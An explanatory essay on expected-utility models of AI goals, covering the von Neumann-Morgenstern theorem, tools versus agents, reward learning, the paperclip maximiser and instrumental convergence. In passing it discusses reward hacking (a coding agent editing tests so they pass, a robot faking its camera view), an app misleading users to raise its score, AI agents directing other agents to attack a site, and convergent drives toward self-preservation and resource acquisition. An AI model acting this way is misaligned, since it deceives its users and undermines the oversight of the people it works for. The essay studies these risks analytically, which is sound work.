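# Expected-utility models of programmed goals and the runaway optimisation of narrow metrics

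## Utility functions and expected utility

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It models a chooser as ranking the possible results of its actions, assigning a number to each result, and taking the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Economists use it to model consumers and investors, and philosophers debate it as a theory of rational choice. Some writers on AI safety have concluded from it that a program whose numbers depend only on one narrow quantity will sacrifice everything else for slightly more of that quantity. Whether this follows depends a good deal on what the numbers mean, which is less than most people assume at first.

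### Outcomes, lotteries and the formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility theory with a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. She can end up dry and unencumbered, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. These are the outcomes, the results that an agent (anything that chooses, whether a person or a program) cares about for their own sake. Which outcome she gets depends on whether she takes the umbrella, which she controls, and on the weather, which she doesn't.

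The walker prefers one outcome to another when she ranks it higher, and she is indifferent when she ranks the two equally. A utility function, written u, assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. A lottery is a list of outcomes and their probabilities, which add up to one. If the chance of rain is 60%, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of getting wet and a 0.4 chance of staying dry without having to carry it.

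The expected utility of an act a is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that the agent does a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. A maximiser is a system that picks the available act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the walker's utilities are 0 for wet, 5 for dry with the umbrella and 10 for dry without it. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order, so somebody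 has to find out how big the gaps are.

### Measuring a utility

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a method for measuring utility in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took it up in 1944. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The agent chooses between a middling outcome for sure and a gamble that yields the best outcome with some probability and the worst otherwise. The probability is adjusted until the agent is indifferent between the two, and that probability is the utility of the middling outcome.

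Suppose the walker is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for sure and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of a dry walk without it and a 0.2 chance of a soaking. The gamble's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the umbrella's utility is also 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) measures the utility of holidays in the same way. If someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a three-quarters chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

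The two sets of utilities in the umbrella puzzle describe two different people, the first of whom minds the rain more. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, the umbrella is halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the walker would leave it behind only for a better than even chance of staying dry. With 2, 4 and 8, it is a third of the way up, so any chance above one in three is enough. The chance of dry weather is 0.4, so the first walker takes the umbrella and the second leaves it.

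The choice of 0 and 1 as end points was arbitrary. Multiply every utility by 10 and add 5, and the soaking goes from 0 to 5, the umbrella from 0.8 to 13 and the free walk from 1 to 15. At a 60% chance of rain, the old numbers gave 0.8 for taking the umbrella against 0.4 for leaving it. The new ones give 13 against 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9. The umbrella still wins, and the arithmetic shows why no choice can ever change. Because the probabilities add up to one,

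Σ P(o | a) · (10u(o) + 5) = 10 · EU(a) + 5

so the same stretch and the same shift apply to every act's expected utility, and whichever act was ahead stays ahead. Any positive multiplier and any added constant would do equally well.

"Twice the utility" therefore has no meaning in the theory. On the old scale, taking the umbrella had twice the expected utility of leaving it, and on the new scale it has about 1.4 times, though nothing about the walker has changed. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is double 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios of differences in utility do stay the same. On both scales, the step up from carrying the umbrella to walking free is a quarter of the step up from a soaking to carrying the umbrella. Because every agent's scale can be changed like this, the theory provides no way to convert one agent's units into another's, which is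 a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to add utilities across people.

Utility is also distinct from money. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considered a ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thought it would be sensible for a rich man to buy it for 9,000 ducats, but foolish for a pauper. If, for illustration, utility is the square root of a person's total wealth, someone who owns only 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 94.9 if they keep them and an expected utility of about 70.7 if they buy the ticket. Someone with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 if they decline and an expected utility of about 1,000.5 if they buy. Both maximise the same utility function and differ only in wealth. The square root has diminishing returns, meaning that each further ducat adds less utility than the one before, and this is how the theory accommodates caution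 about money.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The method of measurement assumed that the agent evaluates gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern removed this assumption. They stated four axioms about preferences between lotteries, without referring to utility, and proved that any preferences satisfying the axioms can be represented by a utility function and the formula above.

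- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. A traveller with no view at all on Bangkok against Cardiff, not even that they are equally good, violates it.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C. Anyone who prefers a car to a boat and a boat to a bicycle should prefer the car to the bicycle, to take the example of Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*.
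- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill are already accepting a minute chance of death for a small gain.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble on A to the same gamble with B in A's place. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

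By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. Levine (2026) states in *Math for AI Safety* that u is unique up to replacement by au + b, where a > 0. This is the same freedom of scale as in the umbrella example.

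The proof uses the measurement method to construct u. Completeness and transitivity order the outcomes from worst to best. Continuity guarantees that every outcome has a matching gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. For example, a lottery might give a 0.5 chance of the free, dry walk, a 0.3 chance of the umbrella and a 0.2 chance of a soaking. By independence, replacing the umbrella with its matching gamble, which has a 0.8 chance of the best outcome, does not change how the agent ranks the lottery. The theorem assumes that the agent accepts probability arithmetic, so the lottery reduces to a gamble between the best and the worst outcomes. The chance of the best is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74, which is also the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers a bigger chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by their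 expected utilities.

Li wrote the proof in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every inference, so people mostly argue about the axioms rather than the derivation. For instance, it is not obvious that a reasonable agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out. People also disagree about whether an agent that breaks an axiom is worse off for it.

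The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, as they are in a casino. A mountaineer considering a summit attempt has weather statistics at best, and must judge how far they apply to that day. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage addressed this with a longer list of axioms, from which one can recover both a utility function and the agent's own probabilities.

### Describing, predicting and prescribing

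Philosophers mostly use expected utility theory as a standard for how an agent should choose. Economists have also used it to describe how people choose, and to predict their choices without any claim about what goes on in their heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice is right to distinguish these uses, because evidence against one need not count against another.

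Expected-utility theory is known to fail in some cases as a description of how people choose. The most famous case is the Allais paradox, named after the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version, people make two choices, with payoffs that depend on drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is between a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 and one in which 34 tickets pay $2,400, with the remaining tickets in each paying nothing. Many of the same people choose the gamble that pays $2,500.

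No utility function fits both answers. The first requires

u(2400) > 0.33u(2500) + 0.66u(2400) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.66u(2400) from each side leaves 0.34u(2400) > 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0). The second answer requires 0.33u(2500) + 0.67u(0) > 0.34u(2400) + 0.66u(0), which reduces to the same inequality with the sign reversed. The pair of answers breaks independence.

Defenders of the theory as a prescription can reply that these people are making a mistake. Critics answer that it is not irrational to pay extra to avoid the one ticket that would leave you with nothing when you could have had 2,400 dollars for certain. One traditional defence is that over many independent repetitions of a gamble, the average gain is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value. This is a fair argument about roulette, but it is much weaker for a choice that an agent makes once, such as a career,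 or for a series of choices in which the result of one changes the odds of the next.

The same distinction applies to software. An engineer who writes a planning program to select the highest-scoring act uses the theory as a prescription. Someone who forecasts that future AI systems will behave as maximisers uses it to predict behaviour, and the appeal of the axioms as a standard of good choice is not by itself evidence for that forecast.

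### Being represented as a maximiser and computing like one

The theorem concerns what an agent prefers and leaves open how it arrives at its choices. For example, a program might have the single rule of carrying an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 20%. Its choices are exactly those of an expected-utility maximiser that assigns 0 to getting wet, 0.8 to carrying the umbrella and 1 to staying dry without it, because 0.8 exceeds the expected utility of leaving the umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 20%. An observer can therefore predict the program perfectly by treating it as a maximiser, even though it contains no utilities and calculates no expected utilities.

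The representation is also not unique. The same observer could put the umbrella's utility at 0.5 and suppose that the program treats a 20% forecast as an even chance of rain, and the predicted behaviour would be identical. A change in the assumed goals can offset a change in the assumed beliefs, so an observer often cannot determine both from behaviour alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice, some philosophers argue that an agent who can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser with orderly beliefs can also be represented as failing to maximise, with disorderly beliefs. Concluding that the agent really has the utility function requires an extra premise that the theorem does not supply.

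In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) study "as-if" agency, the practice of treating a system as though it had goals and beliefs while leaving open whether it truly does. Their mathematical model is simpler than utility theory because it credits the system only with trying to make one goal event as probable as possible. They find that every system behaves optimally for some goal in some environment that it could be said to believe in, though the description may be trivial and there is usually more than one. A robot that moves towards an apple can be described in terms of gears and control circuits, or in terms of wanting the apple. McGregor and colleagues stress that these are two explanations of the same behaviour, not rival hypotheses about what is inside. So finding a goal-and-belief description that fits a program is very weak evidence about how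 the program works. Such a description is useful when it is simple and predicts what the program will do in situations that nobody has yet observed.

Computing expected utility exactly can take an impractical amount of computation. A program that can take any of ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ sequences of actions to compare, even without counting the ways the world might respond to each. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture, since exact maximisation would require searching an exponentially large space of possible futures. Real programs take shortcuts, which can lead to the same choices as exact maximisation in familiar cases but different choices in strange ones.

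## What it means for a program to have a goal

An expected-utility model specifies the actions available to the agent, their possible outcomes, the probability of each outcome given each action, and the utility of each outcome. When people say a program has a goal, they are usually thinking only of the utilities, and even then they can mean at least four different things. The same program may have one goal in its code, another in its training and a third in the description that best predicts its behaviour.

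### Four uses of the word

Sometimes the goal is an objective in the code. An objective is a quantity that people build, train or tell a system to increase, decrease or hold steady. A chess engine lists the legal moves, looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move with the best score. A programmer can find and change the line that calculates the score. Engineers have many names for objectives. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, lists value functions, objective functions, loss functions and reward functions as counterparts of utility in AI systems. A loss function measures error, so minimising it is the same as maximising its negative.

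The goal can also be a reward, a number that a learning system receives after it acts. To increase the reward, training adjusts the system's policy, the rule that maps its observations to its actions. After training, developers often stop calculating the reward, and the policy runs without it.

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, and run in a loop to carry out a task. It has a goal in a more everyday sense. For example, its prompt, the text it starts from, might include an instruction to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon.

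Finally, an observer can fit a utility function to a system's behaviour. The program with the umbrella rule had a goal only in this sense.

| System | Objective in the code | Reward in training | Instruction in a prompt | Utility function that an observer might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None, only a switching rule | None | None | Highest at the temperature on the dial |
| Chess engine | Score of the positions it can reach | None in older engines; game results in self-taught ones | None | Winning above drawing above losing |
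| Google Maps | Predicted travel time | None needed for the route search | None, though the user enters a destination | Shorter journeys for the user |
| Trained game player | Often none after training | Points in the training levels | None | Whatever fits its play, which may not be points |
| Language-model agent | Usually none | Human ratings, passed tests | The user's request | Varies with the task and the wording |

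The goal an observer attributes to a program can differ from the objective in its code, even for a chess engine. An engine that looks only six moves ahead may take a rook and be checkmated on the eighth move. An observer who has seen it win 99 games out of 100 would say that it aims at checkmate, and would usually predict its moves well. But the objective in its code is the score six moves ahead, which explains why it took the rook in the game it lost.

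The thermostat is a harder case. Its whole program might be to turn the heating on below 20 degrees and off above. It doesn't predict the outcome of either action, so it contains nothing that probabilities or utilities could apply to. Levine proposes connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat then turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder still. Someone who had modelled the thermostat as preferring 20 degrees would have to say either that it now prefers the cold or that it falsely believes it is still warming the room. The switching rule explains its behaviour with both devices more simply. A program that predicted the temperature under each action could choose the right one after the rewiring, provided that its model included the new connection. Levine takes this as a mark of a more substantial kind of goal, because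 an agent needs a model of the mechanisms around it to keep succeeding when they change.

### Dewey's observation-utility maximiser

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) describes a general program with all four parts, which he called an observation-utility maximiser. The program acts, observes something, acts again, and continues until some final step. The record of all its actions and observations is a history. If h is the history so far, the program takes the action

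a* = argmaxₐ Σ P(H | h, a) · U(H)

where the sum runs over complete histories H, from the first step to the last. P(H | h, a) is the probability that H is how things turn out, given what has happened so far and that the program does a now. U(H) is the utility of the whole history, and "argmaxₐ" means the action a for which the sum is largest. This is the formula from the umbrella example, with complete histories in place of outcomes such as getting wet.

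Dewey wanted an alternative to programs that maximise reward. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot presses a button to reward it whenever the floor looks clean. If the robot maximises the expected number of button presses, its best plan may be to press the button itself. An observation-utility maximiser calculates U from its own history, so if U counts the days on which it has seen a clean floor, pressing the button doesn't increase U. The robot could still increase U by taping a photograph of a clean floor over its camera. Because histories include actions, the designer can give a low utility to any history in which the robot does this, but only if she thinks of it beforehand.

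Dewey did not expect designers to write down the right U. He proposed a program that keeps a list of candidate utility functions, assigns each a probability based on the history, and maximises their probability-weighted average. This requires all the candidates to be on a common scale, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not provide. Multiplying one candidate by a thousand would make it determine nearly all of the program's choices.

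The formula barely constrains a program's behaviour until somebody specifies U and the actions, since any behaviour fits some utility function over histories. The actions matter just as much as U, though most discussions of runaway programs concentrate on U.

### The route planner and the roads

Google Maps became a standard example through *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it, was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. As he understood it, Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one.

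A simplified route planner shows how the four parts fit together. Its actions are the routes from the user's location to the destination, and the outcomes are journey times. The probabilities come from traffic forecasts, and the utility of an outcome is minus the number of minutes. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes with probability 0.75 and 60 minutes with probability 0.25, while the road through town always takes 32 minutes. The motorway's expected time is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30 minutes, so the planner recommends the motorway.

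A new bridge would cut the journey to 10 minutes, far better than either route by the planner's own measure. Yet the planner will never propose the bridge or try to get it built, because it chooses only among sequences of existing roads. This limit comes from the options it searches, not from a safeguard. A faster computer or a cleverer algorithm would find the best existing route sooner, but would still not produce a plan for a bridge.

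Now suppose engineers connect the same planner to the city's traffic lights and leave it minimising one user's journey time. The best action is now to turn every light green along her route and hold the cross streets at red until she has passed. The utility function has not changed. So whether a program with a narrow goal will sacrifice everything else for it depends on what the program can do and which of those actions its search includes.

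Naudé argues that expected utility theory suits AI systems only in narrow applications, or "small worlds", where worries about a program's values become ordinary questions of safety. This describes a route planner reasonably well, but it is less reassuring about an agent that can run any command on a computer, because nobody can list in advance everything a sequence of commands might do.

Even the ordinary planner affects the roads, since drivers follow its directions. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that is partly a reply to Karnofsky, mentions Braess's paradox, in which each driver takes the fastest route available and everyone ends up slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning. The northern route begins with a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and ends with a motorway that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has a similar motorway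 and narrow road in the reverse order. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Then an app shows the drivers a back street that takes almost no time and connects the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. The first driver to use it gets across in about 40 minutes. The others follow until all 4,000 cars use both narrow roads, and each journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody gains by going back to the motorway, because that would take 40 + 45 = 85.

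The app gave every driver the fastest route and made every journey 15 minutes longer. The delay was a side effect, because the app's search treated the traffic forecast as fixed and compared only routes. If engineers scored the app on the total time of all journeys in the city, it would also compare the effects of its advice on traffic. It could then cut journeys to well under 80 minutes, mainly by hiding the back street from most of its users.

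### Tools and agents

Karnofsky used Google Maps to argue that advanced AI need not be an agent, which he defined as a program that acts in order to maximise something. In his account, a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity given a fixed set of data, then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps, as to any set of actions, but he thought it a mistake to say that the program as a whole wants anything. Its search has an objective, but the program has no reason to trick its user into taking a particular route.

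He also thought the default expectation should be that artificial general intelligence, meaning software more capable than people in every relevant way, would be a tool, because nearly all the software he knew of could run as one. IBM's Watson, for example, had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could as easily have listed its top answers with a score for each. He complained that the charity's writings simply assumed an agent.

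According to one reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, people will replace tools with agents because they want the job done, not just advice. If a person's approval takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading, and a firm that removes the person will outcompete one that doesn't. People who are kept on to approve decisions may also stop checking them, like drivers who follow their GPS without looking at the road.

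The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because choosing actions helps them learn. A trial that can stop as soon as its result is clear often needs far less data than a trial of fixed size, and a program that chooses its own training examples can similarly learn more from fewer examples. Karnofsky had anticipated part of this, suggesting that a tool could report that more data would help and explain how to collect it, and that people could automate the collection step by step as they came to trust it. His approach addresses safety better than speed.

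*Tools want to become agents* gives a more ingenious reply. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses all available resources, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let the tool do the work. This is plausible, but the tool does not become an agent unless a person follows the plan.

I find Karnofsky's distinction less clear in the case of the city-wide traffic app. The app only displays routes, as a tool should, but its engineers score it on what happens after people see them, so misleading its users can be its highest-scoring action. A tool is safe in Karnofsky's sense because it scores each plan on its merits, without counting the effects of displaying the plan. This doesn't depend on whether the software can also act directly.

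By about 2023, commenters in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about who had been right. One reread Karnofsky and concluded that his fairly narrow claim, that AI need not be agentic, seemed to have predicted the AI of the time. Another thought that AI was plainly heading towards agents unless people coordinated to prevent it. Developments since then favour the second commenter's view of what companies build. Levine observes that the first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, while their successors browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that AI companies want agents because their customers do, and argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents anyway.

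Karnofsky's point about separable steps has held up better. Software can show a language model's output to a person or pass it straight to a computer to run, without changing the model.

### The reward hypothesis

Agents of this kind usually learn partly from reward, so it matters which goals a reward can express. Many researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward, accept the reward hypothesis. It states that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas.

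In one sense, this is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) supposes that the goal is to follow a particular policy that depends only on the current situation. A designer can then give a reward of +1 for every action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. But the designer must already know the right behaviour, and people usually train a system because they don't know it.

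The hypothesis is more interesting, and no longer always true, when the goal is a preference about how things turn out. Suppose a delivery robot passes two junctions, and its owner wants it to keep to one side, left at both or right at both, and doesn't care which. The robot receives a reward at each junction that depends only on the junction and the turn. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for left and right at the first junction, and l₂ and r₂ those at the second. Each consistent route should earn more than each mixed one, so

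l₁ + l₂ > l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + r₂ > r₁ + l₂

The left-hand inequality requires l₂ > r₂ and the right-hand one requires r₂ > l₂, so no choice of rewards satisfies both. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks of this general kind that no Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, can express.

The owner could satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms by assigning 1 to the consistent routes and 0 to the others, so her preference is not irrational. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that, given some assumptions about how to interpret the hypothesis, it holds for Markov rewards if and only if the preferences satisfy those four axioms and a fifth. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that what a step adds to the total does not depend on what comes after it. The owner's preference violates this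 axiom because turning left first is good if the robot turns left again and bad if it then turns right. The paper also gives a procedure for turning preferences that satisfy all five axioms into a reward function.

Engineers can often get round this limit by giving the system a memory. If the robot's current situation includes its previous turn, a reward for repeating that turn is enough. The completeness axiom causes a problem that is harder to fix. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that rewards can express only goals in which every pair of outcomes is comparable and all values share a common measure. A hospital might want a scheduling program to protect patients' privacy and shorten waiting times, but have no view on how many extra minutes of waiting would be as bad as a breach of privacy. Any single reward that covers both goals will set a trade-off between them, even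 if nobody at the hospital has considered it.

### What training with reward produces

Even a reward that expresses the designer's goal perfectly may not become the trained system's goal. Alex Turner made this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

Suppose a game player's policy is to go right with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise go left, where θ is a number that training adjusts. With θ at 0, the probability of going right is 0.5. The player goes right and receives a reward of 10. A common training rule adds to θ the learning rate times the reward times a slope, so a reward of zero would leave θ unchanged. The slope measures how fast the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with θ, and here it is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of going right becomes about 0.62.

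In this calculation, the reward sets the size of a change to the policy. The policy maps a picture of the game to a move, and it need not contain any quantity that represents reward. Turner concludes that we should ask which computations a reward strengthens, instead of assuming that the trained system will pursue reward. The strengthened computations may well be aimed at something that was merely correlated with reward during training.

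Levine cites Turner's essay and experiments by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. The program had been rewarded for reaching the coin, but a preference for the end of the level fitted its behaviour better.

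The main reply to Turner is that training selects for policies that earn more reward, so it penalises any habit that loses reward during training. If the coin had appeared in random places, running right would have earned less than finding the coin. The argument goes that as the training tasks become more varied and the system more capable, fewer substitutes for pursuing reward survive, and a policy that works out what earns reward and pursues it will tend to beat the rest. Some programs also represent reward directly. DeepMind's MuZero learns to predict the rewards that follow its moves and uses those predictions to plan ahead, so predicted reward is an objective in the running program as well as in its training.

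I think the selection argument holds for situations that resemble training but supports much weaker conclusions about others. A policy that seeks the coin and a policy that seeks the reward number earn the same amount as long as the coin is the only source of reward, so training cannot favour either. They would behave differently if the program could alter its own score. Levine notes that a theory able to predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, which implies that nobody has one yet.

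A language-model agent also receives instructions, which can conflict with what its training rewarded. Suppose developers train a coding agent by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of tests, and a user later asks it to fix a bug. The agent might edit the tests so that they pass, without fixing the bug. It would then fail to follow the user's instruction but do exactly what its training would have rewarded. An observer who had seen only its successes could not have known whether its goal was to follow instructions or to pass tests.

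Instructions also leave out most of what an expected-utility model needs. "Book the cheapest flight to Lisbon" includes an outcome and a price, but not the probability that a tight connection fails or how much more the user would pay to avoid leaving at three in the morning. It also doesn't list the permitted actions, which might include opening a new credit card to get a discount. The agent's training has to supply the rest, and when it supplies something odd, even the operator will ask what goal the agent was pursuing.

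The instruction can come from another program instead of a person. According to Levine, during the attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents got their goal of hacking the site from another AI agent.

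## How a small advantage in one objective can take all the resources

A maximiser takes the option with the highest expected utility, however small the difference. If one plan scores 10.10 and another 10.05, it picks the first as surely as if the second had scored zero. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes such an agent as choosing by a fixed ranking of the situations it can reach, regardless of which other options are available. A person who slightly prefers one of two projects will often do some of each, but a maximiser does so only if some mixture ranks highest, which depends on the shape of its utility function.

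### Ten hours and two objectives

Suppose a program has 10 units of effort, say hours of machine time, to divide between objectives A and B. If A gets a hours and B gets b, the program's utility is

1.01a + 1.00b

Ten hours on A score 10.10, an even split scores 10.05 and ten hours on B score 10.00, so the program gives all ten hours to A. It does this even though choosing A over B adds only 0.10 to utility, a hundredth of what ten hours on B add over leaving the machine idle. If someone lowers A's weight from 1.01 to 0.99, ten hours on A score only 9.90, and the program gives all ten hours to B. At a weight of exactly 1.00, every split scores the same.

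In economics, a corner solution is an optimum that gives everything to one use and nothing to the others. It arises here because each hour moved from B to A loses 1.00 and gains 1.01, no matter how many hours A already has. Every move is therefore worth making, and the program stops only when B has no hours left.

Now give each objective diminishing returns by taking natural logarithms:

1.01 ln a + 1.00 ln b

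Extra time on A now adds utility at a rate of 1.01/a, which falls as A gets more hours, while extra time on B adds it at a rate of 1/b. The program gains by moving time to whichever has the higher rate until the rates are equal, which happens when a = 1.01b. A then gets about 5.02 hours and B about 4.98. With a weight of 0.99, A gets about 4.97 hours, so raising the weight from 0.99 to 1.01 moves about three minutes to A, compared with all ten hours in the linear case.

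The objectives may also be complementary, like bolts and nuts that are useful only in pairs. If the machine can make one bolt or one nut an hour, the number of pairs is min(a, b), the smaller of the two amounts, and the best split of ten hours is five each. Six hours of bolts and four of nuts would make only four pairs. If the machine becomes slightly better at bolts and makes 1.01 an hour, the best split gives bolts slightly less time, about 4.98 hours, because an even split would now make more bolts than nuts.

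Even with diminishing returns, one objective can still take all the time. With ln a and ln b, utility falls without limit as either objective's share approaches zero, so both always get some time. But suppose utility is 12 ln(a + 1) + ln(b + 1). After ten hours on A, more time on A would still add utility at a rate of 12/11, or about 1.09, while the first moments on B would add it at a rate of 1. All ten hours go to A again, though this time it took a twelvefold difference in weights.

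Some programs respond to the size of a lead as well as its direction. A common rule called softmax chooses at random, with odds that depend on the gap between the scores. If the only options are ten hours of A, scored 10.10, and ten hours of B, scored 10.00, the simplest version picks A about 52.5% of the time. Such a program is not a maximiser, and its choices depend on the arbitrary scale of utility. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes nothing for a maximiser, but it makes this program pick A more than 99.99% of the time.

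### Adding up utilities and linear utility

One objective received all the hours because each term in the utility was linear in the hours, not because the terms were added together. The logarithmic utility is also a sum, and it produced a nearly even split. The same logarithmic preferences can also be written as a product, because 1.01 ln a + ln b is the logarithm of a^1.01 × b, and a program that maximised this product would divide its hours in the same way.

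Taking one logarithm of the total, ln(1.01a + b), doesn't help either. This function rises whenever 1.01a + b rises, so when the results are certain it ranks the splits in the same order, and the program still gives all ten hours to A. Diminishing returns protect B only if they apply to each objective separately, so that the value of another hour on A falls as A gets more hours, while the value of an hour on B stays high.

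Utility can also be linear in a product without being linear in the effort that makes it. Suppose the machine overheats, so that output is the square root of the hours spent on each product. A program with a utility of 1.01 for each unit of A and 1.00 for each unit of B then spends about 5.05 hours on A and 4.95 on B. The original example allocated all the resources to one product because returns were constant at both stages, from effort to output and from output to utility. Increasing returns also lead to such allocations, which is one reason why people specialise.

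All of these compromises depend on there being a second objective. Consider a program whose utility is the natural logarithm of the number of paperclips. Going from one million to two million adds about 0.69, and so does going from one billion to two billion. One more clip on top of a billion adds about a billionth. That is still more than zero, and the program has nothing else to spend its effort on. In the ten-hour example, this is ln a plus zero times ln b, and all ten hours go to A. (A finite target, such as a hundred clips, raises difficulties of its own.)

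### The paperclip maximiser

Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* defines an imaginary agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, the agent's utility is linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the example in 2003, and it has become the standard illustration of a capable agent with a worthless goal. The conclusion that the agent would turn everything it could reach into paperclips rests on four premises.

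The utility function has a single term that never stops rising. The term need not be linear, since a logarithm also keeps rising. A program whose goal was to give each office enough paperclips for the week would be different, because its utility would stop rising once every office had enough.

The function also gives zero weight to everything else. If the other terms are linear, a small positive weight is hardly better than zero, because B would get no hours even at a weight of 0.99 against A's 1.00. With logarithms, a weight of 0.01 on B against 1.00 on A gives B about 1% of the time, or six minutes of the ten hours. A quantity missing from the function gets nothing except as a side effect, whatever the shape of the curves.

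The argument also assumes that resources are useful for the goal. Making paperclips takes metal, energy and machines, so almost anything made of matter could help. This assumption would fail for a program whose only goal was to keep its own electricity use as low as possible.

Finally, the program needs a wide set of actions. If it controls only the speed of one wire-bending machine, the best it can do is run the machine at full speed all night. This may produce a large pile of paperclips, but the program cannot buy a mine. The route planner that could never propose a bridge was safe for the same reason.

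An example that was meant to be encouraging shows why the action set matters. In 2021 David Silver and three colleagues argued that maximising reward could be enough to produce intelligence, and imagined an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to recognise pebbles and understand the tides, then persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and build a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that this is strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser. The agent's reward is the same whether it is walking along a beach or running a company, but it can do much more to collect pebbles when it runs a company.

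### Resources as a means to most goals

The paperclip maximiser matters as an example because systems with many other goals would also seek resources. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly all advanced AI systems would share certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, develops the same idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, though people with very different aims find it useful to do so.

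Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

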